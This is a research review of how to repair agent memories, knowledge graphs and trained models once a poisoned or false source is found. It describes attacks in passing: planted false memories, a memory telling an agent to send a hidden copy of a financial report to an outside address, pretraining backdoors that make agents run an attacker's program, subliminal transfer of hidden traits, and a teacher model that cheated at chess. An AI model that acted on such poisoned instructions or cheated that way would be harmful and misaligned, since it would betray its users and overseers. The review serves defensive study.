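| Summaries | 119 | 41 |
| All | 29,475 | 6,248 |

If the two complete builds were about the same size, roughly 60% of the items in each were missing from the other. Differences in the early layers carry into later ones, because different claims lead to different merges, links and summaries.

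The numbers in the last column are probably smaller because the build without the retracted papers could reuse the stored answers mentioned earlier. Saving every answer may therefore be a partial remedy, since a pipeline can then rerun only the steps whose inputs changed, as Retro does for ordinary programs. It would help less with an agent that has a running context, because removing one document changes the prompt for every later step.

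Reducing the model's randomness may not be enough to make its extractions repeatable. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) describes extracting information repeatedly from the same drug-manufacturing documents while holding constant the temperature, the setting that controls random word choice. The number of extracted items, their descriptions and their links to the text still differed between runs. The paper suggests that the service running the model may have been inconsistent. With only two runs per setting, the results show that extractions can vary but not by how much.

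Software faults can also look like differences between builds. During Choudhary's study, the service returned a message about a usage limit, and the system stored it as the model's answer to 1,123 prompts. As a result, two builds contained no extracted information. One of them was going to be the repeat build, which would have made the random variation look even larger. A check for empty graphs caught the problem. The audit would have missed it because it tests the model's decisions and doesn't check whether a stored answer came from the model.

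### What the labels achieved and what they cost

Based on the audit's results, Choudhary chose to trust the labels on merges and inferred links and to delete any summary that had lost evidence. The table compares this cleanup policy with the usual cleanup and with trusting every label. "Sound results" is the share of a perfect cleanup's results that each policy also returned.

| Measure | Delete only extracted claims | Trust all labels | Trust all except summary labels |
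|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated searches after the retractions | 28.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Contaminated searches after withdrawing a relation | 36.8% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Sound results after the retractions | 89.3% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Sound results after withdrawing a relation | 86.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Much of the gain probably came from the inferred links, which make up 88% of the graph and get their labels from fixed rules. The model's reports on its own summaries made the results slightly worse. Deleting all 28 affected summaries that had a clear verdict would have removed only one live summary.

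A simpler policy ignores alternative evidence and deletes everything that had used a withdrawn statement. It left no contaminated searches, but that result was close to guaranteed because the study looked for dead items only among those whose labels mentioned withdrawn evidence. The policy lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the sound results, so the labels' advantage over it was small in this test, and a hospital might prefer the simpler policy. The advantage should grow where outputs often have several independent sources.

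Keeping the labels took few resources. They took up 1.35 of the graph's 5.45 megabytes, and a plain list of sources would have needed 0.82 megabytes anyway. Writing them accounted for about a quarter of the model's output during construction and would have cost about $0.30 at list prices. A cleanup took between 1 and 21 milliseconds and no model calls. The audit requires more computation, with five model calls for each of the 82 affected merges and summaries, but Choudhary intends it as an occasional test of which labels to trust.

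### What the audit cannot detect

The audit tests whether the model would write something again, which it may do even when the remaining sources don't support it. If the model learned a retracted finding in training, it may reproduce that finding from memory after the papers are removed, and the audit will count it as live. A variation of the test suggests that this happens. When Choudhary hid the earlier conclusion and asked only whether two names meant the same thing, Sonnet accepted more merges than before, apparently relying on how the names looked and what it had learned in training. Nobody has checked the affected items against the remaining abstracts by hand, though there are few enough to make that practical.

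The study built its graphs from 150 to 300 documents and used only Anthropic models. It did not test how labels perform as a collection grows. Its searches returned single items, so it did not measure how much one dead link could impair an agent's reasoning across a chain of links.

The audit's more serious blind spot is evidence that a label omits. The audit examined an item only if its label mentioned something withdrawn. If a retracted paper had influenced a summary but the model left that paper out of the label, the audit would have counted the summary as sound without testing it. It would also miss the omitted battery fire in note 11. To estimate how often this happens, someone would have to rerun a sample of outputs whose labels don't mention the withdrawn source, chosen from a log of everything the model had in its context.

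## Experiments on repairing agent memory after a bad source is found

An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can go on using a bad source long after the task that introduced it. Suppose the city's agent saves "the battery lasts twelve years" from document 7. A week later it uses this memory to write another, "no battery replacements before 2038", and to save a budgeting procedure that omits replacements. Deleting the first memory leaves the other two active. Neither mentions document 7, and the procedure contains no figure to search for.

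*Deployment Time Memorization Foundation Model Agents* describes the same problem with private information. An agent may copy a fact into summaries, caches and embeddings, and these copies can outlast the original record. The paper therefore proposes separately measuring what remains in each kind of storage after a deletion.

### A test in which deletion mostly worked

One large experiment seems to show that deleting the bad memory is usually enough. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in 1,227 scenarios and later gave agents tasks where those memories mattered. Across ten models without defenses, 62.6% of answers matched what the attacker wanted. When an agent had retrieved the false memory, the researchers removed it from the retrieved material and gave the agent the same task again.

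| How the attacker planted the falsehood | Corrupted answers that became correct |
|---|---|
| In one false memory | 95.7% |
| Across several memories, each harmless on its own | 88.9% |
| In a memory that matters only in a certain situation | 92.2% |

An example of the second kind is a set of three statements from different conversations: there are two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. An example of the third is an instruction to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address.

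But few derived copies existed in this test. Two of the three memory designs stored only the original text, either whole or split into separate facts. The third also stored a note on each message and a summary of the whole episode. Gao and colleagues removed each poisoned message together with the records made from it. The agents also hadn't saved any new conclusions from using the false memory in earlier tasks, as the city's agent did with its budget. The test therefore shows that agents usually recover when someone removes a falsehood and its copies, but not that removing only the original would work.

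### Withdraw everything, then rebuild

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemoRepair*, tackled the harder case, in which a memory store already contains many items built on the bad source. Their system works in four steps:

1. It follows the recorded links forward from the bad source and takes everything it reaches out of use.
2. It decides how to rebuild each item, for example by rerunning a calculation or having a model rewrite a summary. If the remaining evidence isn't enough to rebuild an item, the item stays out.
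3. It chooses which of the possible rebuilds are worth their cost.
4. It rebuilds the chosen items in order, tests each one and returns only those that pass. If an item fails, anything whose rebuild required it stays out too.

In the bus example, note 7 would stay out because it has no other source. MemoRepair could rewrite summary A from notes 1 to 6. The report could return only after the new summary A passed its test and the system rewrote the report from it.

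Like delete-and-rederive, this method removes too much at first and then restores what it can. The third step is new, because rebuilding with a language model costs money. Each rebuild *i* has a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and a number λ sets how heavily cost counts. MemoRepair looks for the set of rebuilds with the highest total of

wᵢ − λcᵢ,

on the condition that the set includes every rebuild that another one in it requires. Suppose that λ is 1, that rewriting summary A has a value of 1 and a cost of 3, and that rewriting the report has a value of 6 and a cost of 2. Summary A loses 2 and the report gains 4, so the pair is worth 2 and the system rebuilds both. If the report's value were only 3, the pair would be worth −1 and the system would rebuild neither. A standard graph algorithm finds the best set exactly.

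Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents calling software tools (ToolBench) and on long tasks that draw on earlier sessions (MemoryArena). In each test they deleted a source, corrected it, or changed the interface of a tool that procedures in the agent's memory relied on. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use after the same events, while MemoRepair left none.

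The 0% follows from the test's assumptions and is not an experimental finding. MemoRepair had a complete record of which items came from which, and it withdraws everything the record links to the bad source. A crude policy that withdrew the same items and rebuilt nothing also scored 0%. The six other systems have no procedure for withdrawing derived items, so their figures show how common the problem is in systems not designed to prevent it.

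The experiment is more informative about how much a system can restore after withdrawing everything:

| Event | Restored on ToolBench | Most that any policy restored | Restored on MemoryArena | Most that any policy restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source deleted | 22.4% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Source corrected | 45.1% | 48.8% | 33.1% | 35.6% |
| Tool interface changed | 36.5% | 38.7% | 17.0% | 18.4% |

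These percentages exclude items that the system had already marked for permanent removal. Where there were such items, the share of all withdrawn items restored was even lower. Choosing rebuilds by value and cost restored nearly as many items as attempting every feasible rebuild, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

An agent can rebuild its memory from a corrected source, which isn't possible when the source is a fabrication like document 7. Having a corrected source doubled the share of restored items on ToolBench and raised it more than sixfold on MemoryArena.

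Some of the unrestored items should have stayed out, because many records and final answers on MemoryArena needed the deleted source as an input. But Zhao and colleagues did not count how many of the withdrawn items still had enough evidence behind them, so the results don't show how many good outputs the method discarded. Their task score doesn't show this either, because they calculated it from the numbers of missing and outdated items that each task used, not from whether agents completed the tasks.

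The method is also very sensitive to gaps in the record, because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. When the researchers deleted 0.5% of the recorded links at random, 8.6% of the affected items stayed in use. Deleting 1% left 17.7% in use, and deleting 5% left 61.8%. These figures are close to what would happen if the system could reach each item only through an unbroken chain of about 19 links. With 1% of links deleted, such a chain would be broken about 17% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹).

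In one test, skipping the initial withdrawal cut the repair time by almost half, but every affected item stayed in use during the repair. Whether that is acceptable depends on the trade-off described earlier for quarantine. Another test compared the final checks. A check that a rebuilt item had the right structure passed 88.6% of the outdated items it should have rejected, and a check that it still worked on old tasks passed 29.8%. The full set of checks rejected all of them.

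### Rolling back one failed task

Withdrawing everything that depends on a bad source is wasteful when most of it has other support. Dependency-guided rollback, a memory repair method from Wang, Yu and colleagues, discards the faulty memories but looks for other support before discarding anything else. It starts after someone has noticed a wrong answer and identified the memories at fault, and it has to correct the answer and clean up the memory store.

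One of their cases involves a customer-support agent. Its memory correctly recorded that an order had shipped and that the refund window for home goods was 30 days. A later update changed the window to 45 days, and the agent gave a customer the wrong figure. The repair has five stages:

1. **Build the graph.** The agent's software has logged the memories and tool results that each step cited and the memories that each step wrote. The method turns these entries into links without guessing at missing ones.
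2. **Trace the damage.** It goes from the faulty memory back to the update that produced it, then follows the links forward. Here it reached 21 items, including later claims, answers and memories. A step that merely came later doesn't count as affected.
3. **Check for independent support.** It looks for evidence outside the affected group that each claim, plan, answer or memory also cited. In this case, four memories reachable from the faulty summary passed.
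4. **Plan the repair.** It deletes the faulty memory and marks unsupported steps as invalid. It then works out which of those steps could have influenced the final answer.
5. **Rerun those steps.** The agent repeats them in their original order, using the repaired memory. It wrote a new summary with the 30-day window and gave the right answer.

The second stage ignores mere order, which avoids the huge number of links that a running context creates. But the method would miss the fact that the agent left the battery fire out of note 11, unless the log listed document 7 among that note's sources.

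A price comparison shows why a repair may need to rerun tools. A false memory raised one shop's price for a product from $63.99 to $88.67, so the agent recommended a competitor at $66.95. Deleting the memory didn't restore the correct price, so the agent had to run the comparison tool again, and only the rollback method did so successfully. A repair planned by a language model also deleted the false memory but didn't produce the right answer.

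### What the independent-support check accepts

To guard against the circular support described earlier, the check accepts only evidence from outside the affected group, so two suspect notes can't support each other. It also doesn't count a user's request as evidence for a claim or plan, because a request prompts a step but doesn't confirm what the agent concludes.

The check is lenient in other respects. A claim passes if it has one unaffected source, and the method doesn't test whether that source covers the whole claim. Wang and colleagues give the example of a travel plan that fixes both a destination and a budget. The plan passes if it cites one sound source for the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. In the bus report, citing document 12 would be enough to keep the claim about overnight charging. That document gives only the number of buses, so a correct support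 label would never list {12} as a sufficient set for the claim.

The check also treats a memory as good evidence unless someone has identified it as faulty. If an attacker planted two false memories and the city found only one, the other could preserve claims that rest on both.

The method quarantines an unsupported derived memory only if it also contains a number, date, identifier or status word that appears in the faulty memory and in no clean one. It finds these by matching text patterns, so an unsupported claim like "a long service life" would probably stay active. The experiment hardly tested this condition, because 141 of the 143 derived memories that the method considered passed the support check. The method quarantined none of them.

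### Correct answers that went wrong again

Wang and colleagues built 150 test cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each contained at least one memory that was poisoned, outdated, taken from another user or distorted by summarizing. After each repair they checked the new answer. If it was right, they loaded the repaired memories into a fresh agent and asked the last question again, to see whether the failure returned. These are the results with GPT-4o:

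| Method | Right answer after repair | Of those, failed again | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memories | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete memories used by affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Repair planned by a model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Rollback without the support check | 88.0% | 26.5% | 98.6% | 6.5 |
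| Rollback that reruns most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

Rollback corrected 128 of the 150 answers, and the repair planned by a model corrected 116. But 34 of rollback's corrections failed when the agent was asked the question again. Multiplying the correction rate by the share of corrections that lasted gives a lasting correction in about 63% of cases for rollback and 68% for the model's repair. Rollback is better if the user will ask only once, but if the agent will keep using its memory, as is usual, the model's repair was slightly better in this test, though it needed more model calls.

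Outdated memories account for 25 of the 34 repeated failures, and no poisoned case failed again. In the outdated cases, the agent had failed to replace an old fact with a new one, so the new fact was also missing from the store. Deleting the old fact therefore wouldn't have been enough to pass the retest, which counted a missing fact as a failure. This may explain why most of the repeated failures involved outdated memories, though the researchers didn't test the explanation.

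The last two rows of the table show what parts of the method contribute. Without the support check, the method corrected slightly more answers but lost 1.4% of the good memories. The check prevents some needless deletion, but it also keeps a few things that the method should have rerun. Both differences are small, and each method ran only once. Rerunning most of the steps had a much larger effect, cutting repeated failures from 26.6% to 7.1%. With this rerunning, about 78% of cases ended with a lasting correction, but it took about four times as many model calls.

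Rollback's higher rate of repeated failures may be specific to GPT-4o. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, rollback and the model's own repair corrected nearly the same share of answers (73.3% and 74.0%), and rollback's corrections failed again slightly less often (9.1% against 10.8%). With Qwen3.6-27B, rollback corrected more answers than the model's repair did, and its corrections failed again less often (6.1% against 19.6%).

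A second set of 50 cases used longer procedures from an existing memory benchmark. Rollback corrected 68.0% of them, and the model's repair corrected 26.0%. Most of these cases had several poisoned memories. In one, the same wrong button label appeared in a record of a web page, in an observation drawn from that record and in a saved short answer. The model's repair deleted all three memories but still produced the wrong label. Rollback looked up the page again and replaced all three.

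In *Selective Revocation and Replay*, Uyar tested a related method for agents that keep their memory in local text files. The method revokes everything derived from the suspicious items and reruns the affected writing steps. If it can't rerun them reliably, it restores an earlier state, which is safer but discards more. Across eight chains of tasks, it was the only method that stopped all the explicit attacks while retaining some later work.

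### Beliefs, summaries and actions

The right repair also depends on what the bad source produced. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, designed a shared memory for several agents in which every record has a type. When someone retracts a record, the system finds everything derived from it and responds according to type:

| What came from the bad record | Response | In the bus example |
|---|---|---|
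| A belief | Revoke it permanently | "The battery lasts twelve years" |
| A summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it until someone rebuilds it from sound sources | Summary A |
| An action that someone can reverse | Record that it needs a compensating action | A provisional order that the city can cancel |
| An action that nobody can reverse | Log it as a leaked effect | An email to the supplier |

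Quarantining a summary makes sense because most of its content may come from other sources. MemTX treats beliefs more harshly, revoking every belief derived from the bad record without checking for other support. If the agent had based the charging time on both document 3 and document 7, MemTX would revoke it, and the agent would have to record it again from document 3 alone. In two of the most difficult test cases, MemTX retracted everything it should have, but no agent rebuilt the final belief in the time allowed.

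Li and colleagues checked the repair routine by using a program to examine 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system. In all of them, retracting a record deactivated every record derived from it. An earlier check had found a fault that left some derived records active, which the researchers corrected. These checks show that the routine follows the recorded links, but they don't show whether any links are missing.

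The system's main weakness was incomplete links. In one group of tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. MemTX and the eight systems compared with it failed every case in this group, with all five models. No recorded link connected the summary to the private record, so revoking that record would not have affected the summary. Rollback and MemoRepair would miss the copy for the same reason.

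### What nobody can undo

Like Retro, these methods can't recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent. A compensating action, such as sending a correction or asking for a refund, needs someone outside the system to cooperate. MemTX records that a compensating action is needed but doesn't carry it out.

A reversible action can also become irreversible over time. MemTX classifies each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, but Li and colleagues point out that a refund may be reversible when the agent issues it and irreversible once the payment settles. Discovering the bad source sooner can therefore let people reverse more of the damage.

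If an affected step placed an order, rerunning it may place a second one. Wang and colleagues therefore require that tools with such effects either have a state that the repair can reset or come with a compensating action. This is easy to arrange in their benchmark, which used simulated tools.

Repair comes too late for some actions, so MemTX tries to delay them. It holds new memories as drafts until they pass several checks, including one for conflicts with existing records, and blocks irreversible actions while any recent draft is still pending. In 24 simulated refund decisions, agents using MemTX never issued a refund based on a wrong value, with any of the five models. With GPT-5.5, the closest competitor did so in a quarter of the decisions.

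In a harder set of tests, the delay sometimes failed because a false tool result led to an irreversible action before there was a draft for the system to hold back. A stricter setting also requires at least one fully checked memory before such an action, but the memory need not be related to it. For example, a verified record of the number of buses would satisfy the rule for a payment based on the battery's lifetime.

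### Purging by source

A simpler cleanup removes every memory that came from a distrusted source. Each memory needs a label giving its origin, but no record of how it depends on other memories. In *memorywire*, Munirathinam (2026) describes a common format for agent memories that includes such a label, and tests how well it helps clean a poisoned store.

The test planted 30 harmful entries of five kinds. Its score combines the share of poison removed (*E*), the share of useful memories kept (*U*) and how well the store resists the poison's return (*R*):

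score = 2EU/(E + U) × R.

Doing nothing scores zero because *E* is zero, and erasing everything scores zero because *U* is zero. The score is therefore a fair summary of both errors, although it gives them equal weight and a hospital would weigh them differently.

Purging by source scored 0.64, the best of seven procedures. A set of content detectors from OWASP, a software security organization, scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. These detectors look for leaked secrets and the typical wording of hidden instructions, but most of the planted entries were plausible false statements, like a twelve-year battery life, with nothing suspicious in their wording.

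Purging by source removed four of the five kinds of poison. The fifth was a false instruction inside a genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method removed it without also destroying useful memories. Suppose a note correctly records that the city runs 400 buses and adds that the agent should always recommend a certain supplier. Deleting the note to remove the instruction would also lose the fleet size. The memorywire tool quarantines suspicious entries like this for a person to read. Munirathinam suggests cutting out only the harmful passage in future, much as single sentences were removed from a summary in Choudhary's experiment.

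Munirathinam built both the tool and the benchmark, and 30 entries is a small sample. The comparison with content detectors is still plausible, because the difference is large and has an obvious cause. The 0.64 figure is less certain to hold elsewhere, because it depends on how much useful material came from the distrusted sources. A city that stopped trusting everything its agent found on the web would lose far more than document 7.

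### What the tests take for granted

These experiments begin at different points, and most of them supply information that the city would have to find for itself:

| Test | How the bad memory comes to light | How the method finds what came from it |
|---|---|---|
| MemPoison's deletion test | The researchers know which one they planted | Records share an identifier with the planted message |
| MemoRepair | The test names it | A complete record of links |
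| Dependency-guided rollback | The test names it | Links logged by the agent's software |
| MemTX | The agent has to retract it | Links declared when a record enters memory |
| memorywire | Someone lists distrusted sources | It doesn't; it removes only entries with those source labels |

Finding the bad memory is often the hard part. Gao and colleagues also tested filters that examine each memory before the agent saves it. One filter, which looks for conflicts with existing memories, cut the success rate of single false memories from 45% to 5%. With this filter, falsehoods spread over several memories still succeeded in 23% of cases, and those that take effect only in a certain situation succeeded in 28%. Someone investigating afterward at least knows that something went wrong. But if a falsehood is spread over three harmless-looking memories and they recognize only one, a repair that starts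 from that one will leave the other two in place.

The recorded links are just as doubtful. Zhao and colleagues removed at most 5% of the links in their test, and even that left most of the affected items in use. The graphs in *SearchAtlas* were rebuilt from ordinary search logs and probably lacked a larger share. A city whose agent didn't log its sources from the start would therefore probably get much worse results from these methods than the published ones.

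*MemSecBench* (2026) comes closer to a full test. In each of its 310 cases, a false memory is planted, the agent does a task that may rely on it, and a repair then has to remove it without losing good memories. The score for the repair depends on the final contents of the memory, not on the agent's own report that it has deleted something.

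## Experiments on poisoned training data and the models derived from it

A corrupted document can also end up in a model's training data, where nobody can simply delete it as they could a poisoned agent memory. Suppose the city trains a small model on 50,000 documents, including document 7, to answer staff questions about buses. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the text in those documents more likely. Each document changes the parameters slightly, and every answer depends on them, so the dependency graph links each document to the model and the model to each answer. If the model has given 10,000 answers, withdrawing any one document marks all 10,000.

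Most of these links make no practical difference. An answer about ticket prices would probably be the same if the model had never seen document 7. The city needs to know which behaviors the document changed. For a prompt *x*, its effect on an unwanted answer is

effect(x) = P(unwanted answer to x, trained with the source) − P(unwanted answer to x, trained without it).

The second probability comes from a model that the city would have to train from scratch. Researchers can train both versions of a small model. Their experiments show that an effect can be close to zero for nearly every prompt and very large for a few.

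### How little poison can matter

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two other institutions, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger. The trigger was a particular phrase, and the behavior was meant to be producing gibberish.

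At every model size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

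Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behavior. They poisoned 0.1% of the early training text so that an agent would run an attacker's program when it saw a certain kind of file path. All later training used clean data. In the main test, the agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and they counted the attack as successful if it ran the program at least once. The attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts with a model of 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion.

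Allowing 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it is. An agent that runs the program in 8% of attempts has about a 93% chance of running it at least once in 32. The type of trigger also mattered greatly. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters instead of the file path, the attack succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model.

A larger model can retain less of a poison's effect than a smaller one. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking text to make models favor one company over a competitor. After clean assistant training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two studies differ in the behavior, the poison and the later training, so they don't show which of these explains the different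 results. The city can't tell from a model's size whether later training removed the poison.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, but this may not remove false claims either. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to create false beliefs. A claim of a twelve-year battery life, for example, could easily survive in new wording.

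None of these figures is a safe limit for document 7. A model might need more or fewer repetitions to learn a false fact than to learn a backdoor, and web pages that repeat the fabricated test would add more repetitions.

### Removing the effect without retraining

If the city knows all the poisoned documents, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without them. This is often affordable when the poison entered during fine-tuning, because the city can go back to the original model and repeat only that stage. When the poison entered earlier, retraining may cost as much as building the model did. Researchers have therefore developed unlearning methods, which are meant to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples.

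Early results for machine unlearning were poor. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model, GPT-2. They gave each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. No method matched retraining across the different attacks.

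Continuing to train on clean data worked fairly well against poison that lowered overall accuracy. In one test, it raised the image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. Continued training usually failed against poison aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, based on a simplified model, that this is because the parameter change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the changes that clean examples produced, so more clean training barely moved the parameters in the needed direction.

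An operator will rarely know every poisoned example. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested what happens when someone finds only some of them. They altered 1% of the images in a training set, removed 80% of the altered images and retrained the model from scratch. The remaining altered images were still enough to teach the model the unwanted behavior.

The number of poisoned documents left may matter more than the share removed. In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. Removing 200 of the 250 before retraining might therefore prevent the backdoor, although Souly and colleagues did not test partial removal.

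Selective Synaptic Dampening did better than retraining when most of the poisoned data had not been identified. The method weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. But it reduced the model's general accuracy, and it failed completely when the corruption was swapped labels, such as cats labeled as dogs.

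Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, refined this method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Subtract the Corruption*, a 2025 paper on image models, shows that the refined method can be unreliable. Potion reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to below 3% in five of six settings, but in one of those five the model's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 18.2%. In the sixth setting, Potion ruined accuracy and the trigger still worked 83.3% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning preserved accuracy but left the trigger working every time in all six settings.

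Results with language models have since become more encouraging. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a method for summarization models that flags likely poisoned examples and then trains the model to unlearn them. Across nine models and six datasets, 92.6% of the flagged examples were poisoned, and the method restored 85.3% of the original behavior. Each round took about eight minutes, compared with several hours for retraining. *RapidUn* (2025) reports that its method weakened the trigger in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters more than the other approximate methods tested.

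Both tests poisoned about 10% of the fine-tuning data, which gives an unlearning method many examples. They don't show that such a method could find and remove the effect of 250 documents among hundreds of millions. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning on image models, found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. The newer results therefore weaken the 2024 conclusion for heavily poisoned fine-tuning sets, but not for rare poison in a model's early training.

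### Models trained on a poisoned model's outputs

Suppose the city's bus model wrote 100,000 practice answers for training a second model before anyone discovered that document 7 was false. Deleting the answers that make claims about battery life may not be enough, because experiments on subliminal learning show that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the phenomenon in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

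1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. They fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student about its favorite animal, and it often names the owl.

The instruction given to the teacher slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced each number in the lists with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. When the signal lies in frequencies across the whole dataset, no single list looks suspicious, and deleting a few lists changes almost nothing.

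*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of why the starting model matters. A preference for owls corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and shifting the activity in that direction also changes which numbers the model chooses. A student that learns to imitate those numbers therefore shifts in the same direction. In a different model, the same numbers may have a much weaker connection to owls.

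Tang and colleagues measured how much the starting model matters. They trained many students under different settings and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. The middle column below gives the share of runs in which a student favored the target animal more than every control did. The last column gives the typical increase in the probability of naming that animal in those runs.

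| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

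Transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but sharing one makes strong transfer much more likely. The medians also obscure exceptions, since the largest increase with different initial parameters and data order was 61.1 points.

The training method matters too. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) reported that the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. Feng and colleagues later showed that full fine-tuning reduces the risk but does not remove it. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, the smallest add-on produced a student that named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when there was far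 more data.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that more complex behavior than a harmless preference for an animal can pass through unrelated data. One teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered 23.5% of prompts with female names in French, and none of those with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

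The French experiment is closest to the city's problem because the teacher had learned a hidden rule in training. But the conditions favored transfer. The teacher and student came from the same model, and in several experiments, including the chess one, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, which contain more information than the text alone. Even so, the student always learned the trait less well than its teacher.

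*Phantom Transfer*, by Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), tests filtering more realistically. Teacher models with a hidden preference for a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, gave short answers to ordinary requests. The researchers removed answers that matched any of about 100 text patterns or that a model judged even slightly favorable to the subject. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including those from other model families. For example, a Llama model named Ronald Reagan as its favorite in 74% of answers, compared with none after training on clean data.

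Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 defenses on the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. One was a filter given exact details of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted. Another used a different model to paraphrase every answer. The data did contain some clues. For example, one answer that the informed filter removed listed "bin liners", a British term, among things people forget for a party. Feng and colleagues report that later investigations attribute the transfer between model families to such traces, which people and models can often recognize. Recognizing a slant across a dataset may be easier than finding every answer that contributes to it.

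Dilution helped here, unlike in the gibberish experiments. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the share mattered more than the number. Most of the other tests used only poisoned answers, so they were a severe test of the filters. A city that mixed a few of its model's answers into a large clean dataset would face a smaller risk from this kind of poison.

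The city can use a content filter to remove explicit statements about battery life, but the filter can't establish that the remaining answers are safe. If the second model started from the same original model as the first, the safer choice is to remove everything the first model wrote, which requires a record of which model wrote each answer. This would discard many good answers, but replacing them would probably cost the city less than retraining a model again.

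### Tracing a behavior to its training examples

If the city notices that its model gives a wrong battery lifetime but doesn't know why, it can try to work backward to the responsible documents. Many tracing methods use gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error on a piece of text would change with a small change in each parameter. A simple score for a training example *z* and an unwanted output *y* multiplies matching entries in their gradients and adds up the results:

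score(z, y) = g(z) · g(y).

A high score means that training on the example changes the parameters in a way that also makes the output more likely. The score is an estimate, because training on one example changes how the model responds to later ones.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start from an unwanted output. They train the model slightly toward it and slightly away from it, then look for the training examples on which the model's error changes most. They still describe the general problem of tracing outputs to training data as open.

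Another approach uses a known bad output to find the poison and then retrains without it. The method in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* alters the affected image and looks for training examples whose estimated influence on it drops sharply, which happens consistently for poisoned examples but not for clean ones. It worked against three attacks on image models. However, someone must first notice a bad output, which is difficult with a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

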